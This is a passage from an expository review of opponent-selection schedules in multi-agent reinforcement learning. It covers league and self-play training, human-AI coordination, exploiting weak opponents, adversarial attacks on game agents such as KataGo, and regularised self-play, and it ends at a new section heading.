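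Joint training produced agents that depended on their training partners. The four agents from one run almost never collided with each other, because each had settled on a different line around the course. When each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, presumably because the copies all tried to fly the same line. Agents trained against their past selves, with or without the league, completed about 90% in the same kind of four-drone race.

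Geles and colleagues also simulated 64,000 races between four agents trained in different ways. League agents completed the largest share of the race, with an average lap of 4.96 seconds. Agents trained only against their past selves were slower, at 5.06 seconds, and completed about 80% of the race. Solo-trained agents were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds, and took the most first places, but they crashed in most of their races. They might be the best choice if only first place counts.

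Comparing agents trained only against past selves with those trained in the league nearly isolates the effect of the opponent schedule, since the main difference is that 25% of the league agents' opponents came from outside their own history. But the mixed fields included solo-trained and jointly trained drones, which only the league agents had practised against. Races between eight copies of the same agent are a fairer test, because training never involved more than four drones. The league agents completed 56% of those races, more than the agents trained only against past selves.

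The league agent also raced a Swiss drone-racing champion one-on-one. It completed all five races, while the champion completed 53% of the distance on average, often crashing after taking risks to catch up. This is good evidence that the agent copes with a human opponent, but not that league training is the reason, because agents trained in the other ways did not race the champion.

### When the reward explains the style

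Geles and colleagues trained their drones with a reward that penalised collisions and flying within 20 centimetres of a rival, although they write that the agents learned to race safely "without explicit safety constraints". When they weakened the penalty for flying close and kept the league, the drones flew faster and crashed more. The agents' caution therefore came from the reward as well as the opponents.

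The same problem arises with Gran Turismo Sophy, a superhuman agent for the car-racing game Gran Turismo. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), experts had to guide Sophy's behaviour through its reward functions, so its opponents alone can't explain how aggressively or fairly it drives. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) includes a version of Sophy that trained only against the game's built-in drivers, without a population of learning agents. Comparing this version's aggression with the original's could help separate the effect of opponents from that of rewards. But the paper uses this version as a benchmark for a new camera-based agent, and mainly measures the distance by which each agent wins or loses.

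Other researchers try to control driving style mainly through the reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) aims to train aggressive and timid Gran Turismo drivers by learning different reward weights for overtaking and collisions. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding an agent only for winning made training unstable and encouraged agents to focus on interfering with each other. They instead rewarded the agent for its time advantage throughout the race, with a bonus for winning.

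### Strategies that answer the opponent

Fieni and colleagues' agents make a Formula 1 team's decisions about fuel, battery power and tyre changes. In each training race, the learner faces an opponent drawn at random from its top-ranked past versions. A new version joins this pool when its Elo rating exceeds the best so far by 10 points.

The agents learned the undercut, a familiar tactic in motor racing. The car behind changes its tyres first, gains time while the leader is still on worn ones, and is in front once the leader has stopped too. In one simulated race, the trailing agent stopped on lap 19 and its rival on lap 22. The rival rejoined behind it and lost by 12.8 seconds.

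Fieni and colleagues ran an ablation on the part of the network that processes observations of the rival. All four of their best agents finished faster from behind than an older agent that lacked this part. The experiment shows that the agents make good use of what they see, but not whether they would have learned the undercut by playing against the latest version of themselves.

Hide-and-seek gives a longer sequence of moves and countermoves. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earn +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. The hiders have some time to prepare before the seekers can move. Neither team earns anything for touching an object.

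| Games played (approximate) | Team that adapts | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before building |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
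| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The seekers have little use for a ramp until the hiders have built walls, so each team's progress creates the next problem for the other. The last two steps surprised the researchers, who hadn't realised that the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it.

Baker and colleagues attribute the sequence to competition through self-play, but it also depended on other training conditions. Fewer stages appeared when the starting layouts varied less, and hiders trained with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the stage of locking the ramps away. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes much less once they had to track the full scene. This supports the claim that competition led to tool use, although these agents also had a different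 reward. The results don't show whether training against a pool of past teams would have produced the same stages as training against current opponents, or produced them sooner.

The rules of the game also determine which behaviours are worth learning. Rho and colleagues used similar mixtures of recent and older opponents in all their games, but simulated ants learned turning and pushing in sumo, while humanoids learned guards and punches in boxing.

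### Partners with different levels of skill

In cooperative games, an agent can score well in training by learning habits that work only with its training partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) warned that agents trained together may settle on an opaque way of coordinating, which fails when a human doesn't play the expected part. For example, two agents that meet in a corridor may learn to each step to their own left. If one of them then meets a person who steps to the right, they block each other.

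Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They tested it in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, which let each develop its own habits. They saved three checkpoints of each agent: one untrained, one halfway to its final score and one fully trained. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 checkpoints. The checkpoints no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

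Old checkpoints stand in for less skilled partners here, whereas competitive schedules use them mainly to prevent cycling and forgetting. To test the checkpoints' value, Strouse and colleagues trained with only the 32 finished agents. In another test, they gave those 32 agents different network designs. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Test partner | With past checkpoints | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
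|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

This is the clearest ablation of past checkpoints among these studies of behaviour. The results with the human imitation are the most informative, because no agent in the table had trained with one, whereas the checkpoint pool already contained untrained agents. Removing the checkpoints also cut the pool from 96 partners to 32, so some of the gain may come from having more partners. Varied networks helped only when the checkpoints were missing.

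In a study with 114 participants, teams of a person and an agent also delivered more soup when the agent was trained with Fictitious Co-Play than when it was trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with a model that imitates human play. Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three. Removing past checkpoints from its training partners significantly lowered its score with people.

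Strouse and colleagues also found that people often stood still, which rarely happens in ordinary self-play but does happen with untrained partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens, which suggests it was better at getting around its partner. One participant said some partners got "stuck" until the participant moved away. In kitchens with two cooking pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used one pot about 55% of the time and the other 45%, much like the human players, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

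Strouse and colleagues caution that more complex games might need an unrealistically large pool of training partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead trains a generative model on simulated partners. The model can then be adjusted with a small amount of human data.

### Beating predecessors but not other opponents

Training against past selves can also make an agent better at beating its predecessors than at beating other opponents. In *BRExIt*, Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) came across a possible example while preparing test opponents for Connect Four. They trained an agent with PPO, saved a copy after every game and drew its opponents evenly from all the copies. They then froze the versions from 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games, and each later version consistently beat the earlier ones.

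The researchers next measured how much search a simple tree-search program needed to win 80% of its games against each version. It needed 95 search iterations against the earliest version and 79 against each of the other two. So the earliest version was the hardest for the search program to beat, although it lost to both its successors. In their main experiments, the researchers labelled it "strong" and the 600,000-game version "weak". AlphaGo's developers had seen a related reversal, in which the network that played better was less useful for guiding search.

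The proposed explanation is that the earliest version played more randomly, which disrupted the search program's short plans. The later versions may also have learned to exploit mistakes that their predecessors made but the search program did not. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers trained the agent only once, with one schedule, so the result can't be attributed to the pool of past versions. It does show that an agent can get steadily stronger within one training run without getting stronger against a different kind of opponent.

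### Learning from deliberately weak players

A pool of strong agents gives a learner little practice at taking advantage of poor play. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, therefore added deliberately flawed opponents to the training of a poker agent. AlphaExploitem trains against three pools:

- a small league of its highest-rated past versions;
- a wider collection of past versions, including weaker ones;
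- hand-written players with typical human faults, such as a "maniac" who raises almost every time and a "nit" who plays only good hands.

The agent also reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can play differently against a maniac and a nit instead of learning one compromise for both. Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent in Leduc poker against the eight flawed players from training and 12 new ones. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last row shows the most that any policy could win from each player, averaged across the players.

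| Policy | Flawed players from training | New flawed players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem with the record | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best possible | 1.53 | 1.92 |

When it had a record of earlier hands, AlphaExploitem won about 72% of the maximum possible amount from familiar players and 60% from new ones. The equilibrium policy won less than 30% from either group. Without the record, AlphaExploitem did no better than the equilibrium policy against new players, so most of its advantage came from adapting during a session.

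Hiding the record measures how much memory helps, but not how much training against flawed opponents helps. An agent trained only against a league, without memory, won about 0.5 per hand from the familiar players, but it differed from AlphaExploitem in its opponents and network, and needed different training settings. Murgoci and colleagues also trained an agent without memory against the new pools, but they didn't train one that had memory and never faced the flawed players. An agent with memory might therefore have learned some of the same skills from playing past versions alone.

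The risk against strong opponents is harder to judge. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against a fixed equilibrium policy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it did not give up basic strength. But an equilibrium policy doesn't target its opponent's weaknesses, so in rock-paper-scissors a player who always chooses rock still breaks even against the uniform mix. Similarly, in the study's own Kuhn poker figures, the nit breaks even against the equilibrium policy when results are averaged over both seats, but loses 0.25 big blinds per hand to a best response. Breaking even with an equilibrium policy therefore rules out only some mistakes. A better test would be to train an opponent to exploit the frozen agent.

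### Hard to exploit or good at exploiting

A designer who wants an agent to profit from weak opponents usually has to let the agent be somewhat exploitable. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The agent can choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, favour paper, or always play paper.

| Agent's policy (rock / paper / scissors) | Average score against this opponent | Exploitability |
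|---|---|---|
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| 26⅔ / 46⅔ / 26⅔ | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Every 0.05 the agent gains against weak opponents adds 0.2 to its exploitability. If all other opponents know how to counter the agent, playing paper more often raises its average score only when more than 80% of its opponents are weak. If the weak players always choose rock, the threshold falls to 50%. The right choice therefore depends on whom the agent will meet after training. An agent that plays strangers for money will attract people who look for its weaknesses, while one that plays casual users may meet few such people.

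Training an agent to be hard to exploit requires different opponents from training it to exploit others. The first aim requires opponents that search for the agent's weaknesses, while the second requires realistic weak players and some way for the agent to recognise them. AlphaStar's developers divided these aims between the main agents and the exploiters.

A single agent can also try to do both. Hernandez and colleagues gave BRExIt's tree search a model of its opponent, but used the model's predictions only to decide which of the opponent's replies to examine first. The search could still find better replies and prepare for them. They expected that if the search assumed the opponent would always move as predicted, the resulting policy would be brittle, especially if the model was wrong.

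AlphaExploitem relies on its memory to tell weak opponents from strong ones, so an opponent could mislead it by pretending to be weak. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can always choose rock while the agent plays the uniform mix, which loses nothing on average, and then play scissors once the agent switches to paper. In poker, pretending to be weak usually loses chips, but a player could lose a few small pots to set up a large one. Of the 19 new players in the two poker games, only one ever changed its style, and it did so every 50 hands regardless of what the agent did. The past versions in AlphaExploitem's pools can adapt to their opponents, so the agent had some practice against changing play, but Murgoci and colleagues did not test it against an opponent that was trying to mislead it.

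## How exploitable are these agents, and does training against attackers help?

Researchers can freeze an agent, called the victim, and train an attacker to beat it. Because the victim no longer changes, it is part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a way to win. The attacker resembles AlphaStar's main exploiters, except that it is usually trained after the victim has finished training, so the victim can't adapt.

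### How to read an attacker's win rate

An attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the attacker plays each side half the time, an attacker with win rate w averages 2w − 1. An attacker that wins 97% of its games therefore shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. One that wins 40% averages −0.2, which is a useless bound because a copy of the victim would break even. A 40% win rate against a superhuman program can still reveal a flaw if the attacker loses to amateurs, since such a weak player should not win that often.

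In small games the bound can be close to the true value. The Leduc poker agent that Timbers and colleagues trained would lose 2.39 per game to a worst-case opponent, and their attacker won 2.23, or 93% of that. With the same method, the attacker won only 69% of the possible winnings against a Texas hold'em player that always calls.

In large games, a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent can't be exploited. Timbers and colleagues attacked chess checkpoints of their own version of AlphaZero. The attacker learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or later. The researchers believe the attacker never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from. Nolfi and Floreano's new predators had the same problem with expert prey.

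The attack did work in Go. The attacker steered games towards an almost full board, where the program predicted a win and passed, although the attacker had won under the scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues guess that the program had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since lost the ability to recognise them as losses.

Since some attack will succeed against any imperfect player, the computation an attack requires matters as much as its win rate. Repeating the victim's entire training produces an equally strong player, which wins half its games using 100% of the victim's training computation. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports each attacker's computation as a share of its victim's. An attack that wins most games with a few percent of the victim's computation exploits a specific weakness.

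An agent's results against ordinary opponents are a poor predictor of how it will do against an opponent trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied a two-player card game in which the reigning champion program, ByteRL, picks its moves with a neural network and no search. Rubin's agent also searches, testing plans for the turn against a sample of cards the opponent might hold. It won between 50% and 57% of games against ByteRL, depending on what it assumed about the opponent's deck. Trained attackers won about 90% of games against ByteRL, but only 62% and 69% against two versions of the search agent. The comparison is approximate because the attacked versions had slightly different settings from those that played ByteRL, but the gap is large for agents of similar strength.

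### Humanoids that lose to a fallen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against Bansal and colleagues' agents, which controlled simulated bodies and had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. These victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and earned a reward only for winning.

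In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the attacker won 86% in the same role. The attacker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. In sumo, an agent that falls loses, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker won less often than ordinary opponents did.

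An unfamiliar opponent alone does not cause these falls. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the blocking game. To test whether the attacker was winning through what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a typical starting position for the blocker instead of the blocker's real position.

| Runner | Games won by the ordinary blocker | Games won by the first attacker |
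|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Blindfolded | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both opponents | 57% | About 10% |

Blindfolding the runner made it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost immune to the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to fix the runner by retraining it against a random mix of the attacker and the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against the attacker alone also learned to beat it, but forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against both retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had against the original runner. Unlike the first attacker, they lay where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that retraining had removed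 the purely visual weakness.

Training against past selves had not protected the victims from these attacks, probably because every past self was trying to run, block or wrestle. A larger pool of such past selves would still have contained few opponents that lay down on purpose. The attack worked much less well on four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an attacker can use fewer joint positions to confuse an ant (15) than a humanoid (24), but the two bodies also differ in how easily they fall.

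### The ring that KataGo fails to save

The humanoids were far from expert, so a much stronger victim might have been harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Their attacker started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against the frozen program. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To avoid the problem that had stopped the attacker in chess, the researchers trained theirs first against early checkpoints of KataGo without search, then against later ones, and finally against the latest one with increasing amounts of search.

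The first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory so that the territory would not count, and KataGo passed too early and lost. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attacker completely.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new attacker won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations in its search tree) per move. They estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players.

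In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board only while it has at least one empty point next to it. The attacker sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which is easy even for an amateur, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures it, which normally decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

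The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. In the layered model of Czarnecki and colleagues, where a strategy beats everything in the layers below, all three would have to share a layer. This counts against the idea that a very strong program is no longer part of such cycles. However, the cycle depends on one odd and otherwise weak strategy, so it doesn't show that strong, conventional styles of Go also form cycles.

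More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win no games against superhuman programs. People were better than the attacker at adapting the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. He could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF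 OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses in its Dota 2 agent over four days in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) had announced beforehand that the matches would test how exploitable the agent was, and said it already knew clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one bot. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, these players knew they were playing the agent and could try again.

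Berner and colleagues note that the human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of OpenAI Five's 7,215 wins, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Excluding these games lowers its win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%.

The 42 losses were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team accounted for ten of them. It adds that three other teams won three games in a row, but this doesn't fit OpenAI's total of 29 winning teams. The other 28 teams had 32 wins between them, only four more than one each, so at most four of them can have won more than once, and at most two can have won three games.

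ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the most successful team won ten games in a row with the same plan. Its players spread out across the map's three lanes and avoided group fights. They stopped the computer's minor units from reaching their base, used invisibility to escape, and attacked buildings while the agent reacted too slowly. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the plan probably gave this team much better than even odds.

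OpenAI Five relied heavily on group fights, and its training opponents were all versions of itself, so it may have had little practice against teams that refused to fight. But its training opponents can't explain every weakness, because hand-written code controlled some of its decisions, such as the order in which it bought items. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called the scripted parts a weakness that training wouldn't change.

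Brockman also said, in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, that no one had found exploits as easy to carry out as those that work on hand-programmed bots. That is a reasonable conclusion from four days of human effort, but it is weaker evidence about a trained attacker, which can play millions of games. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years before a trained attacker found its weakness with rings of stones.

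### A population of opponents

Gleave and colleagues had proposed defending agents by training them against a varied population of opponents. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two simple games. A main agent trained against n opponents that had the same network design and objective and differed only in their random starting parameters. Training alternated between the main agent and the opponents. Each opponent received as much training as the main agent, so the total amount of training was n + 1 times that of the main agent alone.

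In a zero-sum version of laser tag, an attacker needed on average less than 60% of its victim's training time to start beating an agent trained by ordinary self-play. Attacks generally took longer against agents trained with larger populations of opponents. With 80 opponents, the attack took almost twice as long as against the self-play agent, but training the defender took 81 times as much computation.

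The population-trained agents' advantage also depended on how long the attackers trained. Attackers that kept training eventually beat these agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, because the attackers' training was unstable and some of the self-play agents happened to be robust. After 50 million steps, the self-play agents were losing less on average than the population-trained agents.

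The second game took much less computation and gave a clearer result. Two agents compete to be nearer a target, but only one of them knows which of two landmarks it is. The attacks failed at first, and Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each player could send the other meaningless symbols. With 50 or more possible symbols, an attacker could use the channel to confuse a victim trained by self-play, even though a sensible player would ignore the symbols. Training against two opponents made the victim much more robust, and larger populations, of up to 16 opponents, were no better.

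Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has. Both results fit this, but two small games are too few to predict the number for Go or StarCraft. The training also didn't encourage opponents to differ from each other, so a population of 80 may have contained far fewer than 80 distinct strategies.

### Patching KataGo with attack positions

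KataGo's developer, David Wu, chose a less demanding defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still played both sides, so its opponent had not changed.

The original attacker soon stopped winning, losing all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the patched networks, it began winning again. Tseng and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two newer networks.

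| KataGo network | Training with attack positions | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's computation as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | About 17 months | 75% | 9% |

The figures after May 2023 show that a year and a half of patches had not removed the weakness. Their rise doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat, because each row shows a different attacker. All four attackers captured a ring, although its size and the shape of the group inside it varied.

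The patches changed which attacks worked. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacker in the third row to KataGo's training data. That attacker won 3% of its games against the May 2024 network, down from 65% against the network it had trained against. It had built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that earlier patches had left it fewer ways to win. The attacker in the last row built a larger, longer ring and won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

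Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. They trained another attacker from an early checkpoint of the original, saved before it learned the ring attack. This attacker learned to set up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which KataGo becomes superhuman. Wu added positions from this attack too, and the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

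That network is the newest version of KataGo in these tests. KataGo began releasing stronger, larger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because doing so would have required more work on their software. The results therefore show that the patches had failed by May 2024, but not whether the larger networks are robust.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each patch stops one attack, a longer series of attacks and patches might eventually stop every attack. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their own copy of the June 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When the victim's results against the attacker stopped improving, they froze the victim and trained the attacker to beat it.

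The victims learned quickly, and with at least 16 visits per move, each one usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers. The training data included games from every previous round, which probably helped prevent forgetting. At 256 visits, the victims won more than 95% of games against the attackers they had trained against, but rarely 100%, even though those attackers were weak players.

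The final victim still lost to three new attackers. One was the ninth attacker in the series, which no victim had trained against. Tseng and colleagues started the other two from checkpoints of the original attacker and gave them no access to the intermediate victims.

| Attacker of the final victim | Share of the victim's computation | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
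| Ninth in the series | 26% | – | 59% |
| New, from an early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| New, from the finished original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% |

The two new attackers won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended network, so the nine rounds made attacks that took little compute to train much less effective when the victim searched deeply. The ninth attacker still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, so the victim remained vulnerable even with deep search.

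The defence also seems to have weakened the network somewhat in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim. KataGo's own patches avoided this risk by using far fewer attack games.

### What the nine rounds lacked

The nine rounds resemble OpenAI Five's opponent schedule, with an attacker in place of past versions of the agent. The victims could still beat their old opponents, so forgetting can't explain the result. The schedule may have had too little variety or too few useful rounds, or the learner may not have generalised from its training games.

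There is some evidence that the attackers used in training lacked variety. Each continued from the previous one, and all nine used a ring. The new attacker that started from an early checkpoint also learned to capture a ring, but in an unusual way. It left many of its own stones open to capture and got the victim to build the ring from links that are normally secure. It then threatened to cut one of these links. The victim protected the link when it should have captured some of the attacker's stones, and lost the whole ring. A victim trained against attackers from several starting points might have seen this tactic earlier.

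The victims also got less practice against good attackers than the number of rounds suggests. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victims, so Tseng and colleagues cut several of the attackers' runs short. In rounds five to eight, the attackers trained against victims using at most 64 visits per move, whereas the victims used 300 in their own training. The attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did especially badly against victims that searched, so the next victim had little to learn from them. Faster ways to train attackers would allow more rounds and better opponents, but no one knows how many rounds would be enough.

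The evidence is strongest for poor generalisation. To a human player, the ring attacks are all the same trick, and capturing the group inside the ring in time defeats nearly all of them. The victims saw many examples and learned to deal with particular shapes, but a new shape could fool them again. If they had learned the general rule, a few rounds with similar attackers might have been enough to stop every ring attack.

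These explanations overlap, because more varied attackers might have taught the victim the general rule. Tseng and colleagues name both generalisation and diversity in training as gaps. Their experiment can't separate the two, since it has no run with several different attackers per round and the same total computation.

### Is self-play itself at fault?

Wu had suggested that the design of KataGo's network might cause the ring weakness. The network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and it may learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. As their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three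 games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to an attacker given extra training against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original KataGo attacker, which had never played against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs on ring positions. According to Tseng and colleagues' summary, the hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

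With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way may explore little. If both copies misjudge an endangered ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, so the mistake won't lose games in training. One of their failed attacks fits this account. An attacker that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps, although attackers that started from much weaker networks had improved by then. But this was a single run, and the attacker might have improved with more training.

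The suspicion that self-play causes this weakness remains unproved, because all the programs that have it are also deep neural networks with tree search, and most follow AlphaZero's training method closely. Tseng and colleagues say that the cause could be deep learning more generally, and that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. The nine-round experiment also counts against blaming self-play alone. Its victims faced opponents that attacked rings in 18% of their games, and still failed to learn a general defence. However, they started from a network already trained by self-play, and played most of their games against themselves. A direct test would train one Go program by self-play and another with a different opponent schedule, keep everything else the same, and attack both.

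Tseng and colleagues suggest two alternatives to AlphaZero-style self-play, PSRO and DeepNash, that might discover strategies like the ring attack and train them away. DeepNash is DeepMind's method for approximating an equilibrium in the board game Stratego. PSRO can train the ring attack away only if its learner finds it, which took the original attacker about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and a careful sequence of easier victims. Training ten best responses for that long each would take about as much compute as training the June 2022 KataGo network. If a learner given less compute missed the attack, PSRO could stop too early, as in the four-strategy game. DeepNash doesn't require training separate best responses, but Tseng and colleagues did not train a Go program with either method.

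## Is an elaborate schedule needed at all?

Leagues and computed mixtures try to keep an agent from cycling by changing whom it plays. Another approach keeps the simplest schedule, in which the agent always plays its latest version, and changes how the agent learns from those games. It uses regularisation to keep the policy from changing too fast or becoming too predictable. In 2025 and 2026, agents trained this way beat the best human players of Stratego and Generals.io.

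### How a penalty damps cycling

An agent that learns only from its latest self can spiral away from equilibrium, as in the disc game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied a rule called magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which pulls the policy towards a reference policy, the magnet. In each situation, the next policy is the π that maximises

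E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

Here A is an action that π picks, q(A) is the action's estimated value in games against the current policy π_t, and ρ is the magnet. KL(π, ρ) measures how much π differs from ρ. It is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) over all actions a, and it is zero when the policies are identical.

The first term favours actions that score well against the current opponent. On its own, it would produce a best response, so a learner in rock-paper-scissors would jump from rock to paper to scissors. The last term penalises large changes to the policy, and a smaller step size η makes the changes smaller. The middle term, weighted by α, penalises distance from the magnet. The magnet often gives every action the same probability, in which case the penalty is largest for a policy that always makes the same move.

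Small steps alone do not stop the cycling. Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of itself, rock scores 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. With η = 1, a single update has these results:

| | Rock / paper / scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 |
| After it, with no magnet (α = 0) | 49 / 32 / 19 | 0.30 |
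| After it, with a uniform magnet (α = 0.5) | 44 / 33 / 23 | 0.20 |

Without the magnet, the learner plays more paper, mostly in place of scissors. An opponent who always plays paper now averages 0.30 against the learner, up from 0.25, because it faces scissors less often. The learner is now easier to exploit, even though the update improved its score against its previous self. With the magnet, the learner also plays less rock and becomes harder to exploit.

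Near the uniform mix, each update without the magnet multiplies the learner's distance from the mix by √(1 + η²/3), or about 1.15 when η = 1. The magnet divides that distance by 1 + αη, so with η = 1 and α = 0.5 the distance shrinks by about 23% per update. The learner spirals inwards only if α is more than about η/6, so a learner that takes smaller steps can use a weaker magnet.

The penalty keeps the learner from settling at the equilibrium when the magnet is uniform and the equilibrium isn't. In the version of the game where a win with rock is worth 2 points, the equilibrium is 25 / 50 / 25. With a uniform magnet and α = 0.5, the learner settles at 34 / 44 / 22, which has an exploitability of 0.12. With α = 0.1 and small enough steps, it settles at about 27 / 50 / 23, with an exploitability of 0.03. One way to get close to equilibrium is to start with a strong penalty and large steps,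 then gradually reduce both.

### A past self as the reference

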